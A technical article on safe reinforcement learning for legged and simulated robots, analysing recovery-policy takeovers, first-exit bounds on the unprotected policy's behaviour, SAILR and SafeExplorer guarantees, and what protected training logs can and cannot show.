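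Statisticians know this difficulty from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. The usual methods require *overlap*, meaning that the first policy sometimes takes the actions the second would take. There is no overlap outside the Go1's safe region, where the recovery policy takes one fixed action in each state. The main policy draws 12 joint targets from a continuous distribution, so it has zero probability of choosing exactly that action.

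Without overlap, the data can still yield a range for the missing value under an added assumption. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) calculates upper and lower limits by assuming that expected outcomes change only gradually between similar cases. That assumption is harder to defend for a walking robot, because a few millimetres can decide whether a foot clears an obstacle. *DOLCE* (2025) describes another response, replacing the original question with one that is answerable from the data. Evaluating the mixed policy instead of the main policy is one example.

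### Whether a takeover was needed

When the recovery policy takes over, the log records what happens next but not what would have happened if the main policy had kept control. Whether the takeover was needed depends on both outcomes. A successful takeover may therefore not have prevented a fall, and a failed one does not show that the main policy would have fallen too.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a filter that intervenes while a language model is writing, whenever the estimated chance of a safe finished text drops below a threshold. The paper defines an intervention as unnecessary, or a false alarm, if the original model would have finished the text safely. The method limits the rate of false alarms. Raising the threshold usually makes the text safer but causes more false alarms.

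By the same definition, a takeover on the Go1 is unnecessary if the main policy would have kept the robot up. A log of takeovers is not enough to determine this. Developers can let a language model write without the filter and check the results, but they cannot return a physical robot to exactly the same point in a stumble. There may also be no yes-or-no answer, because the main policy's actions are partly random and the robot might fall in three out of ten attempts from the same state. The useful quantity is then the probability of a fall from that state, and a single takeover would be little help in estimating it, even if somebody could undo it and try again.

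### Exits after the first

The recovery policy has not acted before the first exit of an episode, so that exit happens as it would have without a recovery policy. Every later exit follows a restart from a state the recovery policy chose.

On the Go1, the main policy resumes at the edge of the region, where a small wobble can take the robot out again, and every new exit counts as a new takeover. If half of all handovers led straight to another exit, a single stumble would produce two takeovers on average. A recovery policy that kept control until the robot stood level and still could instead make later exits too rare, because it would give the main policy a calmer start than that policy could have reached alone.

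Most of the logged exits came after an earlier takeover in the same episode. Daneshmand and colleagues call the start of every takeover a "first exit", and they logged 94,212 of them in one Go1 run. A run of 16 million steps has room for at most 16,000 full-length episodes, plus one more for each fall. Even with 3,000 falls, there could be only about 19,000 episodes, and each has at most one exit that is actually its first. At least 75,000 of the logged exits, or about four-fifths, must have been later ones.

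Episodes without any takeover contain only the main policy's actions, but they are not a fair sample of its behaviour because they are the episodes in which it never left the region. If the main policy has a 0.2% chance of leaving at each step, only about 14% of 1,000-step episodes will have no exit. The average return of those episodes would probably overstate the main-policy return, because it excludes every episode in which the main policy left the region and needed a takeover.

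### A two-state example

A simple model shows how little α can reveal about β. Suppose the robot has only two states, inside and outside the region, and starts inside. At each step inside, the main policy exits with probability p. At each step outside, whichever controller is in charge returns to the region with probability q. Let xₜ be the probability of being outside at step t, so that x₀ = 0. The robot is outside at the next step if it has just exited or if it was outside and failed to return:

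xₜ₊₁ = p(1 − xₜ) + (1 − q)xₜ = p + (1 − p − q)xₜ

Now multiply both sides by (1 − γ)γᵗ⁺¹ and add over all steps. If the main policy is running alone, the left side becomes β, because the missing first term is zero. On the right, the constant p contributes γp, and the rest contributes γ(1 − p − q)β:

β = γp + γ(1 − p − q)β

Collecting the terms with β gives

β = γp / (1 − γ + γ(p + q))

The same formula gives α if q is the recovery policy's chance of returning to the region. The exit chance p stays the same, because the main policy chooses the actions inside the region in both cases.

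Take γ = 0.99, an exit chance of 0.02 and a recovery policy that returns with chance 0.5. Then α = 0.0198/0.5248, or about 0.038. The value of β depends on how often the main policy would return by itself:

| Main policy's own chance of returning, per step | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.038 | 0.66 |

The three main policies' logs would be statistically identical, including the states, rewards and takeovers, except perhaps for the actions the policies propose during takeovers. Yet one policy would spend about 2% of its weighted time outside the region and another 66%. In the first row, β is half of α because the main policy would have returned faster than the recovery policy did. A recovery rate can therefore overstate or understate the main policy's time outside.

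The recovery rate also hides how often takeovers happen and how long they last, although the log records both. An exit chance of 0.002 with a recovery policy that returns with chance 0.041 gives α = 0.00198/0.05257, again about 0.038. This main policy leaves the region a tenth as often, but each takeover lasts 24 steps on average instead of two. In 10,000 steps the first system would have about 190 takeovers and the second about 19. The difference matters for the main policy because, if neither one could ever return by itself, β would be 0.66 for the first and only 0.17 for the second. Anyone monitoring training should therefore report the number and length of takeovers separately, as well as their combined share of the time.

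The plain share of logged steps would also differ slightly between these two systems, even though their α is the same. In a long run it approaches p/(p + q), which is 3.8% for the first and 4.7% for the second. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain the general reason in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. All steps in a training buffer count equally, whereas the discounted definition gives more weight to early ones. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half the total weight, which on the Go1 is the first 0.7 seconds of a ten-second episode. Daneshmand and colleagues' description of α as the fraction of steps under recovery control is therefore strictly an approximation. Weighting each logged step by γᵗ removes the mismatch, provided the log includes the step's position in its episode. Under either way of counting, systems with different exit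 and return chances can still have the same share. For example, an exit chance of 0.002 and a return chance of 0.05 would match the first system's plain share of 3.8%.

A return chance of zero could describe a robot that falls and stays down. The formula keeps counting after the fall, which is how β reaches 0.66. If the episode instead ended after one step outside and a new one began, there would be on average one outside step for every 50 inside, a plain share of about 2%. A main policy that always returned after one step would have the same share. An out-of-region rate calculated this way therefore cannot distinguish a robot that always recovers from one that always falls, unless it is reported with a count of falls.

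## What can be proved from first exits and recovery rates

A training log can be used to bound the out-of-region rate β and the gap between the main-policy return J and the mixed-policy return, even though it contains neither β nor J. The main policy and the mixed policy behave identically until the first exit, so if exits are rare, their results can differ only slightly, whatever the main policy would do outside the region.

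### SafeExplorer's return-gap bound

Daneshmand and colleagues prove that

|J − J_mix| ≤ 2 × r_max × β / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest size, positive or negative, of the reward at one step. Their proof starts from the *performance difference lemma*, a standard formula for comparing two policies:

J − J_mix = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A(s, a)

The average covers the states the main policy visits when it runs alone, with discounted weights, and the actions it chooses there. The advantage A(s, a), measured in reward, is the extra return from taking action a once in state s and then following the mixed policy, compared with following the mixed policy from the start.

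Inside the region, the mixed policy chooses actions as the main policy does, so the advantage averages to zero. Outside the region, the two returns being compared each lie between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so the advantage is at most 2r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. A fraction β of the state weight lies outside the region, and multiplying the three factors gives the bound.

With r_max = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200,000 × β. Each discounted return lies between −1,000 and 1,000, so the gap can never exceed 2,000, and the bound is informative only when β is below 0.01. A direct test on the Go1 put β at about 0.03, above this threshold. Daneshmand and colleagues call the factor multiplying β loose and rely only on the qualitative result that lowering β tightens the bound on the gap.

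They also limit β itself. Suppose episodes start inside the region and the main policy's chance of leaving at the next step is at most η from every reachable state inside. Then β is at most η/(1 − γ), and the return gap is at most 2r_max × η/(1 − γ)³, or 20 million × η. This bound on the return gap is informative only if η is below 1 in 10,000. On the Go1, the recovery policy controls about 5% of steps at the end of training. If takeovers still last about 20 steps each, the robot exits roughly once per 400 steps of main-policy control. That average rate is already 25 times too high, and η is at least as high because it must cover the worst state.

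### Replacing β with the recovery rate

Training reveals α, so the bound would become usable if α put a limit on β. Daneshmand and colleagues try the following:

β ≤ α + D

D is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of states the two policies visit, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of states. The *simulation lemma* bounds D by adding up how much the policies' action choices differ at each step.

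The bound is useless when the recovery policy is deterministic, because the main policy has zero probability of choosing exactly the same action. The total variation distance between their choices is therefore 1, the maximum, even if the main policy's actions all lie very close to the recovery policy's. Summing this distance over the whole discounted episode gives 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound becomes β ≤ α + 100, which always holds because β can't exceed 1.

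Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that finding a certified observable bound remains an open problem, and they suggest three approaches. One is to add random noise to the recovery policy so that its actions overlap with the main policy's, but the resulting bound loosens as the number of action dimensions grows, and the noisy policy is no longer the one protecting the robot. Another is to measure how far apart the actions are instead of whether the distributions overlap, which requires knowing how much the physics can amplify a small difference in actions. The third is to test the main policy alone from time to time.

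Their calculation is more pessimistic than it needs to be, however. Inside the region the two policies choose identically, so the distance between their choices is 0 there and 1 only outside. The standard lemma needs just the average distance over the states that the mixed policy visits, and that average is α. This gives D ≤ γα/(1 − γ), and therefore

β ≤ α + γα/(1 − γ) = α/(1 − γ)

This correction is not in the SafeExplorer paper, but it follows from the paper's definitions and also holds for deterministic recovery policies. Similarly, swapping the two policies in the performance difference lemma replaces β with α in the return-gap bound. So an observable bound exists, but it is weak. A recovery rate of 0.0005 limits β to 0.05, but the Go1's rate of about 0.05 only limits it to 5.

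### A tighter limit from first exits

The recovery rate depends partly on how long the recovery policy takes to bring the robot back, which is irrelevant when the main policy runs alone. Using only the time of the first exit removes this influence. The derivation below again uses only the definitions, and similar results to parts of it have been published for other settings.

Let T be the step at which the robot first leaves the region, counted from zero. If it never leaves, T is infinite and γᵀ is zero. T has the same distribution with or without the recovery policy, because the recovery policy does nothing before the first exit. The average of γᵀ for the main policy alone, written E[γᵀ], can therefore be measured in protected episodes.

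Discounting can be pictured as a clock that stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, which for γ = 0.99 means after about 100 steps on average. It stops at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, which is the weight of that step in the definitions of α and β. So β is the probability that the main policy, running alone, is outside the region when the clock stops, and E[γᵀ] is the probability that the first exit has happened by then.

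A robot that is outside when the clock stops must have left at that moment or earlier, so β is at most E[γᵀ]. And if the clock stops exactly at the first exit, the robot is certainly outside. That happens with probability (1 − γ)E[γᵀ], so β can't be smaller than this. Together:

(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ] ≤ β ≤ E[γᵀ]

The return gap follows in the same way. The two policies earn the same rewards before step T. From then on, each can earn at most r_max per step and lose at most r_max per step, so their remaining discounted returns differ by at most 2r_max × γᵀ/(1 − γ). Averaging over episodes gives

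|J − J_mix| ≤ 2 × r_max × E[γᵀ] / (1 − γ)

This bound is never looser than SafeExplorer's. The left half of the inequality for β rearranges to E[γᵀ] ≤ β/(1 − γ), and substituting that into the new bound produces the old one. By the same reasoning for α, the first-exit bound is never looser than the version based on the recovery rate. It also can't exceed the trivial limit of 2,000, because E[γᵀ] is at most 1.

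Suppose a log contains four episodes, three with first exits at steps 50, 241 and 400, and one with no exit. The values of γᵀ are 0.605, 0.089, 0.018 and 0, which average 0.178. If that were the true average, β would lie between 0.0018 and 0.178, and the return gap would be at most 356.

In the two-state example, an exit chance of p per step gives E[γᵀ] = γp/(1 − γ + γp). The two systems with the same recovery rate now look different:

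| Exit chance per step | α | E[γᵀ] | Limits on β | Largest possible return gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.66 | 0.0066 to 0.66 | 1,329 |
| 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.165 | 0.0017 to 0.165 | 331 |

SafeExplorer's bound would be weaker in both systems even if we knew β. In the most favourable case, where the main policy always returns to the region after one step, the bound is about 3,900 for the first system and 395 for the second.

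The upper limits on β in the table are the values β takes if the main policy never returns to the region, so no analysis of the log could lower them without assuming something about what the main policy does outside it.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) proves closely related results for *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed dataset without new trials. It compares a policy's return in the real world with its return in a learned model that halts, with a penalty, once the policy reaches a situation where the model's accuracy isn't guaranteed. Until then, the model is close to the real world. The paper's theorem contains the same term, 2r_max × E[γᵀ]/(1 − γ), where T is now the first time the policy reaches such a situation. The paper also proves the lower limit on the visiting rate and remarks that a bound based on T "can be significantly better"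 than one based on the visiting rate. The upper limit relies on the fact, which Daneshmand and colleagues use in their own proof, that a robot outside the region at step t must have left it by step t.

### Where the first-exit bound is weak

Like α and β, E[γᵀ] is specific to one main policy and one trigger radius. The Go1 collects about 8,200 steps between updates, enough for only eight full-length episodes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for the error of an average, gives an estimate from eight episodes a safety margin of 0.43 at 95% confidence. With 1,000 episodes, the margin shrinks to 0.039, which adds about 77 to the limit on the return gap. A developer who wants a usable guarantee should freeze the policy and the radius and collect more episodes, keeping the policy's usual randomness. The recovery policy can stay on during collection. At ten seconds each, 1,000 episodes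 would take less than three hours of robot time.

Only the first exit of each episode counts, so SafeExplorer's published exit counts, which include later ones, are unsuitable.

Some episodes also end before the first exit, so T is unknown. If a Go1 episode reaches its limit of 1,000 steps without an exit, γᵀ can't be more than 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so treating it as zero introduces almost no error. With γ = 0.999, γᵀ could be as large as 0.37, and to be safe an analyst would have to use that value for every such episode.

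Discounting makes the bound look stronger than it would for the undiscounted scores that papers usually publish, mostly because it gives little weight to late steps. For an undiscounted episode of H steps, the same argument limits the return gap to 2r_max times the average number of steps left after the first exit. With r_max = 10, H = 1,000 and an exit chance of 0.002 per step, that average is about 568, so the gap could be as large as 11,350 out of a possible 20,000. The discounted bound for the same policy is 331 out of a possible 2,000.

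The bound's most serious weakness is that frequent exits loosen it even when they are harmless. If a normal trot first takes the robot out of the region at step 20 of every episode, E[γᵀ] is 0.82 and the bound allows a return gap as large as 1,636, even if the main policy would never fall. A larger region would lower E[γᵀ] and tighten the bound, but it would also delay the takeovers that protect the robot. At the extreme, HalfCheetah's radius grows until the trigger can't fire before a fall. The two policies are then identical and their return gap is zero, but the robot has no protection.

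A small return gap is therefore not evidence of safety. If both policies fall without ever leaving the region, they earn the same return and E[γᵀ] is zero.

### A limit on falls

A lemma in the proof of SAILR's main theorem deals with safety directly. Wagener and colleagues show that

chance of a violation without overrides ≤ chance of a violation with overrides + chance that the main policy would be overridden

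All three probabilities refer to events before the discount clock stops. The argument again uses first exits. If the main policy causes a violation when running without overrides, the rule either would have overridden an action before the violation or would have accepted every action. The last term accounts for the first case. In the second case, the violation is just as likely with overrides on.

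The last term is E[γᵀ], where T is the time of the first rejected proposal, apart from a possible factor of γ that depends on how one counts steps. The same argument works for a distance trigger if T is the time of the first exit. A developer can observe both terms on the right while the recovery policy is on, and so can put an upper limit on the main policy's own falls without letting it fall.

For a main policy with an exit chance of 0.002 per step, the limit is 0.165 plus the discounted chance of a fall under protection. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the robot leaves the region with probability 0.86, so the corresponding limit on the probability of a fall is at least 0.86. Like the return-gap bound, this limit assumes that every exit would have ended in disaster.

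### SAILR's guarantee without overrides

SAILR's theorem goes further by predicting how the trained policy will behave once the overrides stop. The presentation slides by Wagener and colleagues put it simply: the optimised policy is roughly as safe as the backup. The full statement concerns a main policy whose return in SAILR's altered problem, with its penalty of −1 for an override, is within δ of the best possible. For such a policy,

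chance of a violation without overrides ≤ Q(start, μ) + (η + b)/(1 − γ) + δ

Q(start, μ) is the estimated risk of following the recovery policy from the start of an episode, and η is now SAILR's advantage threshold. The allowance b covers risk estimates that are too low. For every state and action, the estimate plus b must be at least as large as the risk that the estimates imply one step later.

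The middle term comes from the protected system. Each accepted action can add at most η of risk, plus b for errors in the estimates, and the discounted horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The last term comes from the altered problem. If a main policy sometimes proposes rejected actions, replacing them with acceptable ones keeps all the reward the policy earned and avoids the penalty. So if the original policy is within δ of the best, its expected penalty is at most δ. Each override carries a penalty of 1, so the policy's chance of being overridden is also at most δ. Adding this to the risk of the protected system gives the theorem.

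The recovery policy only has to be safe from the starting states, but the theorem also requires every state to offer an acceptable action. Wagener and colleagues show why with a small example. An agent can go to a safe state with no reward or to a dead end with a reward of 1, where the rule rejects the only available action. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of −1, the dead end is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, slightly more than the safe state. The best policy in the altered problem therefore chooses the dead end, and without overrides it causes a violation every time. No fixed penalty works for every problem, because discounting shrinks penalties that come later. A penalty of −2 would fix this case, but if the override came 100 steps later, the −2 would shrink to −0.73 and the dead end would again be the better choice.

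The theorem guarantees little unless its terms are very small. With γ = 0.99, a recovery policy with a risk of 0.01, perfect estimates, η = 0 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the risk is 0.06. Raising η to 0.01 adds 1 to the limit, which makes it useless. Wagener and colleagues used η = 0.2 for their simulated half-cheetah with a planning-based recovery policy, which makes the middle term alone at least 20. The resulting policies were consistently safe without overrides in the experiment, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

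The shortfall δ is a further obstacle. With rewards of at most 1 per step, returns in the altered problem can be as high as 100, so δ has to be well below 1% of that range. Developers can't measure δ in a realistic robot task, because nobody knows the best possible return. The half-cheetah experiments also used a penalty of −0.1 instead of −1, which turns the last term into 10δ. For monitoring, the lemma on falls is more useful than the theorem, because it replaces δ with the probability of being overridden, which developers can measure.

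Safety of this kind can cost performance. The theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π* that a developer might have wanted:

return of π* − return of the trained policy ≤ 2 × P(π*)/(1 − γ) + δ

P(π*) is the discounted chance that SAILR would override π*. If that chance is 0.1 for a very good π*, the trained policy could fall short of π* by 20 points out of a possible 100, plus δ, because SAILR's rule may have cut off the states where π* earns its reward. Compared with a policy that the rule would never override, the trained policy falls short by at most δ.

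The loss in task performance disappears if the best policy is perfectly safe, the recovery policy is the safest one possible, its risk estimates are exact and η is zero. Real recovery policies are rarely that good. An overcautious rule can therefore produce a main policy that is provably safe by itself but much worse at the task than it could have been.

### What each result certifies

| Result | What it limits | What it requires | Available from protected runs? |
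| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeExplorer's bound | Return gap | β | No |
| Recovery-rate bound | β and the return gap | α, below 1 − γ to be useful | Yes |
| First-exit bound | β and the return gap | E[γᵀ] for a frozen policy and radius | Yes |
| Lemma on falls | Violations by the main policy alone | Violations under protection and E[γᵀ] | Yes |
| SAILR's theorem | Violations by the trained policy alone, and its loss of return | A safe recovery policy, sound risk estimates, an acceptable action in every state, and δ | Usually not, because δ is unknown |

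The three bounds that developers can compute are strong only when exits are rare. If a policy almost never leaves the region, the bounds can show that it has little opportunity to behave differently without protection. For a robot like the Go1, whose ordinary gait keeps crossing the boundary, they rule out very little of the range from a harmless wobble to a certain fall.

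## Training runs with the recovery policy switched on

When a robot keeps crossing the boundary of its safe region, bounds based on first exits are too loose to be informative, so researchers mostly train with the recovery policy available and count falls, collisions and takeovers. These counts are the right measure of harm during training, because a fall can damage the robot whichever controller caused it. They are a much less reliable guide to the main policy, and in some studies they provide no information about it.

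### Falls on three simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with five other training methods on HalfCheetah, Ant and the Go1. They ran each method ten times on each robot, using a different random seed each time. Each run lasted 8 million steps (about 111 hours of robot time) on HalfCheetah and Ant, and 16 million steps on the Go1.

The main comparison is with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard on-policy method that SafeExplorer modifies, run without a recovery policy. Two more methods are *ports*, which add an idea from a published recovery method to PPO. Both use SafeExplorer's distance trigger and its frozen recovery policy, and differ from it only in how they handle the recovery steps. One relabels actions as Recovery RL does, and the other also subtracts 1 from the reward at each recovery step, an idea from the 2022 quadruped study by Yang, Zhang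 and colleagues. The last two methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, are *constrained solvers*. They have no recovery policy and train a single policy to earn reward while keeping its average number of falls per episode below a limit, here 0.05.

| Method | Recovery policy? | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Final reward, Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | No | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
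| Relabelling port | Yes | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Relabelling and penalty port | Yes | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| CPO | No | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | Yes | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

PPO had 255 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah (95% interval 148 to 491), 43 times as many on Ant (27 to 79) and 21 times as many on the Go1 (18 to 25). Excluding falls from training the recovery policy, SafeExplorer still averaged about one fall every seven hours of robot time on HalfCheetah, every eight minutes on Ant and every three minutes on the Go1.

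SafeExplorer's falls occurred with its main and recovery policies working together. PPO's came from a different main policy, which worked alone and had trained without protection from the start. The 255-fold reduction therefore doesn't measure how often SafeExplorer's own main policy would have fallen without the recovery policy. The reward figures have the same problem, because the protected methods had the recovery policy available and the other three did not.

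A recovery policy was neither necessary nor sufficient for safe training. On HalfCheetah, the constrained solvers had no recovery policy but fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer, although they earned about 2,750 points compared with SafeExplorer's 3,855. On Ant, both ports fell more often than unprotected PPO, even though they used the same recovery policy as SafeExplorer. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which the main policy keeps leaving the region, the weak recovery policy keeps failing, and the main policy never learns to stay inside.

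The ports leave out Recovery RL's safety critic and the quadruped study's forecasts, so they do not fully test the published methods. The table also uses untuned settings for them. When Daneshmand and colleagues later tried three values of one setting for each port, the best result on Ant was still 15,628 falls. On the Go1, the relabelling port with a smaller radius averaged 1,566 falls, but the runs varied too much to establish a difference from SafeExplorer's 830.

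Falls under the constrained solvers are easier to interpret, because each solver has only one policy that could have caused them. The limit was falls in 5% of episodes. At the end of training on the Go1, the robot still fell in about 96% of episodes with CPO and about 38% with PPO-Lagrangian. Both solvers also exceeded the limit on Ant. Including a safety constraint in the training objective evidently does not guarantee that the trained policy will satisfy it.

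### Failed rescues and missed triggers

In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, running each method ten times per task. Three were navigation tasks on a flat map, one was a maze that the agent saw only through images, and two involved lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, in one case with a moving obstacle nearby. They also used a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. They ran each method three times on the robot.

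They scored each method by its totals over training:

score = (successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and about 3 times higher on the surgical robot. The score measures the main and recovery policies together, and systems that cause very different amounts of harm can score the same. A system with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, and so does one with 999 successes and nine violations. An agent that never moves scores 1, which is higher than the score for 500 successes and 600 violations.

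Thananjeyan and colleagues also plotted successes and violations separately. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every simulated task, but with the moving obstacle it completed fewer tasks than the next best method. Their reward curves include only episodes without violations.

Their most useful measurement for monitoring is the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control. The ranges below cover two kinds of recovery policy, one that acts directly and one that plans ahead with a learned model.

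| Task | Violations with the recovery policy in control |
| --- | --- |
| Lifting a block | 95–98% |
| Maze | 83–86% |
| Maze seen through images | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block near a moving obstacle | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 0% |

In the simpler block task, almost every violation happened after the recovery policy had taken over and failed to prevent it. On the surgical robot, every violation happened under the main policy, because the safety critic had not triggered a takeover. A better recovery policy would therefore help in the block task, and a better critic would help on the surgical robot. This division is imperfect because, as Thananjeyan and colleagues point out, a violation caused by a late takeover also looks like a failure of the recovery policy.

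This breakdown explains the accidents that happened, but it can't show how many accidents the main policy would have had alone.

### Zero catastrophes with a reckless agent

Protected training can produce a perfect safety record even if the main policy favours dangerous actions. The clearest example is *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), which used a person as the first safety layer. For four and a half hours, the person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. Each time, the game received a safe action instead and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the *Blocker* then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

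Losing at Atari does no real harm, so the researchers had to invent catastrophes for the agent to avoid. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it had to avoid dying on the first level. A correct action at the last moment could still prevent each catastrophe, so the person needed no skill at the game.

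Protected agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while unprotected agents had more than 10,000 in each game. Saunders and colleagues then applied the Pong Blocker to other agents, and it stopped every catastrophe, even by an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A count of zero therefore reflects the Blocker's reliability and doesn't show what an agent would do without it.

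In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues let some agents continue without blocking after the period of human protection, but kept the penalty for catastrophes. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of the penalty, so it eventually forgets the danger, enters the zone again and has to relearn to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues conclude that safety requires constant intervention.

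The Blocker was less successful in Road Runner, where deaths are more varied. It cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified. This is a particular danger with learned safety layers because the agent's behaviour changes during training, which exposes the Blocker to situations missing from the person's examples. Training for reward may then lead the agent to situations that the Blocker misclassifies.

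*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), the shorter conference version, leaves out Road Runner, so its results look cleaner than those of the full study. It adds an estimate of the human work saved in Space Invaders. Labelling about 40,000 frames took 4 hours, and the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level. At that rate, a person would need 500 hours to watch all of the training. The paper gives 125 hours, apparently because it counts each four-hour session as one hour.

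### Shields that leave nothing to count

A *shield* is a safety layer that checks actions against a formal safety rule, usually with a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that adds shields to ordinary training code. The paper also extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with random movement and additional agents that can get in the way.

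For every state and action, TempestPy calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a chosen limit. The paper's sample code uses a limit of 0.05 over 15 steps. Because TempestPy calculates the risk from a model, the agent doesn't need to have accidents first, as it would to train a safety critic from experience, but the guarantee depends on the model being accurate.

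The risk figure assumes perfect caution after the current action, so it does not describe the main policy. Suppose an agent always has a safe option but, at each of 15 steps, chooses an action with a 5% chance of immediate disaster. Every choice is within the limit, yet the agent reaches disaster with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A shield that limits the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk, so developers still have to count accidents.

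TempestPy offers two kinds of shield, which produce very different training records. A *post-shield* lets the agent propose an action and replaces it if it is too risky, so developers can count the replacements in the log. A *pre-shield* removes risky actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never proposes an unsafe action and the log shows zero interventions by design. A developer using a pre-shield could instead log how much probability the policy would give to the removed actions if they were available. The agent never experiences the results of those actions, so training does little to correct its preferences for them, and those preferences could be dangerous if someone later switched the shield off.

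A safety record can also belong entirely to the recovery policy, as it did on Hopper in the Gaussian-process experiments of Goodall and Belardinelli.

### How often the recovery policy acted

Falls are rare under good protection, so developers also watch the recovery rate. Daneshmand and colleagues report it for SafeExplorer on all three robots:

| Robot | Recovery rate, whole run | Recovery rate, end of training | Average takeover | Trigger radius, start to end |
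| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 7.8% | 0% | 4.9 steps (0.25 seconds) | 0.01 to 2.0 |
| Ant | 27.6% | 0% | 159 steps (8 seconds) | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Go1 | 12.9% | 4.8% | about 20 steps (0.2 seconds) | 0.05 to 0.20 |

These rates also reflect the combined behaviour of both policies. Ant has the highest rate but by far the fewest takeovers. Daneshmand and colleagues logged 16,366 takeovers in one Ant run, compared with 80,546 in a HalfCheetah run of the same length. Ant's rate is high because its weak recovery policy takes eight seconds to return the agent to the region.

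The recovery rate does not always fall. In an Ant experiment that removed SafeExplorer's imitation of successful takeovers, the rate stayed near 100% for the whole run. The main policy rarely controlled the robot, so it had little chance to improve.

### Why a recovery rate falls

The hopeful explanation for a falling recovery rate is that the main policy has learned to stay inside the region. The reward on Ant supports this. SafeExplorer finished with 2,698 points, while an Ant that stood still for a full episode would get about 1,000. The robot was therefore doing its task, with almost no takeovers by the end.

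But the safe region also grew during training, and a wider region lowers the recovery rate even if the main policy learns nothing. Daneshmand and colleagues chose each robot's final radius in SafeExplorer partly so that the recovery rate would fall, and they describe the growing radius as the practical reason that it does. In a separate HalfCheetah experiment, they used the full radius of 2.0 from the start. The recovery rate was zero in all ten runs because the trigger could not fire before a fall, and the robot fell an average of 3,746 times, about as often as with PPO and no recovery policy.

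Ant's final radius is nearly as permissive. Its normal height is 0.75 metres and it counts as fallen at 0.3 metres. With a radius of 0.41, a level Ant can sink to 0.34 metres before the recovery policy takes over, which leaves a margin of only 4 centimetres. A recovery rate of zero at that stage means that Ant rarely comes close to falling, but it may still move far from its normal stance.

One advantage of a very low takeover rate for monitoring is that the main policy controls nearly all of the remaining steps, so the data mostly describe its own behaviour. Once HalfCheetah's growing radius has disabled the trigger, the run is in effect unprotected, and any later falls are due to the main policy alone. The number of those falls is better evidence of its competence than the total for the whole run, which combines protected and unprotected periods. On the Go1, takeovers continued to the end,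 so no part of the training record shows the main policy's competence this clearly.

A third possibility is that the main policy has learned to barely move. A robot that stands still rarely leaves its region or falls. When Daneshmand and colleagues fixed Ant's radius at 0.1, it fell only four times in 8 million steps, far fewer than in any of the main experiments. But it earned just 990 points, almost exactly the reward for standing still. The recovery rate is needed to tell which controller was responsible. If it was low, the main policy had learned to stand still, and if it was high, the recovery policy was keeping the robot upright. Daneshmand and colleagues also warn that in HalfCheetah, a policy whose training has collapsed rarely falls because it barely moves.

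The protective system may also have changed, as it does in *RECREG* when the recovery policy improves. *UniIntervene++* trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a human as a final safeguard. If takeovers become less frequent, either the robot has improved or the intervention agent now allows behaviour it would previously have interrupted. Saunders and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by freezing the Blocker after its training.

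With a distance trigger, developers can separate learning from a widening region by measuring how long the robot takes to cross a fixed distance. The Go1's radius, for instance, passes 0.1 about a third of the way through training and doesn't shrink after that. In every later episode, the main policy is in control until the robot first crosses 0.1, so the time to that crossing is comparable for the rest of the run. If the recovery rate falls but this time stays the same, the wider region is the likely reason. If the time grows and the reward holds up, the main policy has probably learned to stay closer to a normal stance, whereas a longer time with a falling reward suggests timidity. Developers only need to log the robot's distance at each step, but the measurement can't show whether the main policy could recover by itself after leaving the region.

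## Tests with the recovery policy switched off

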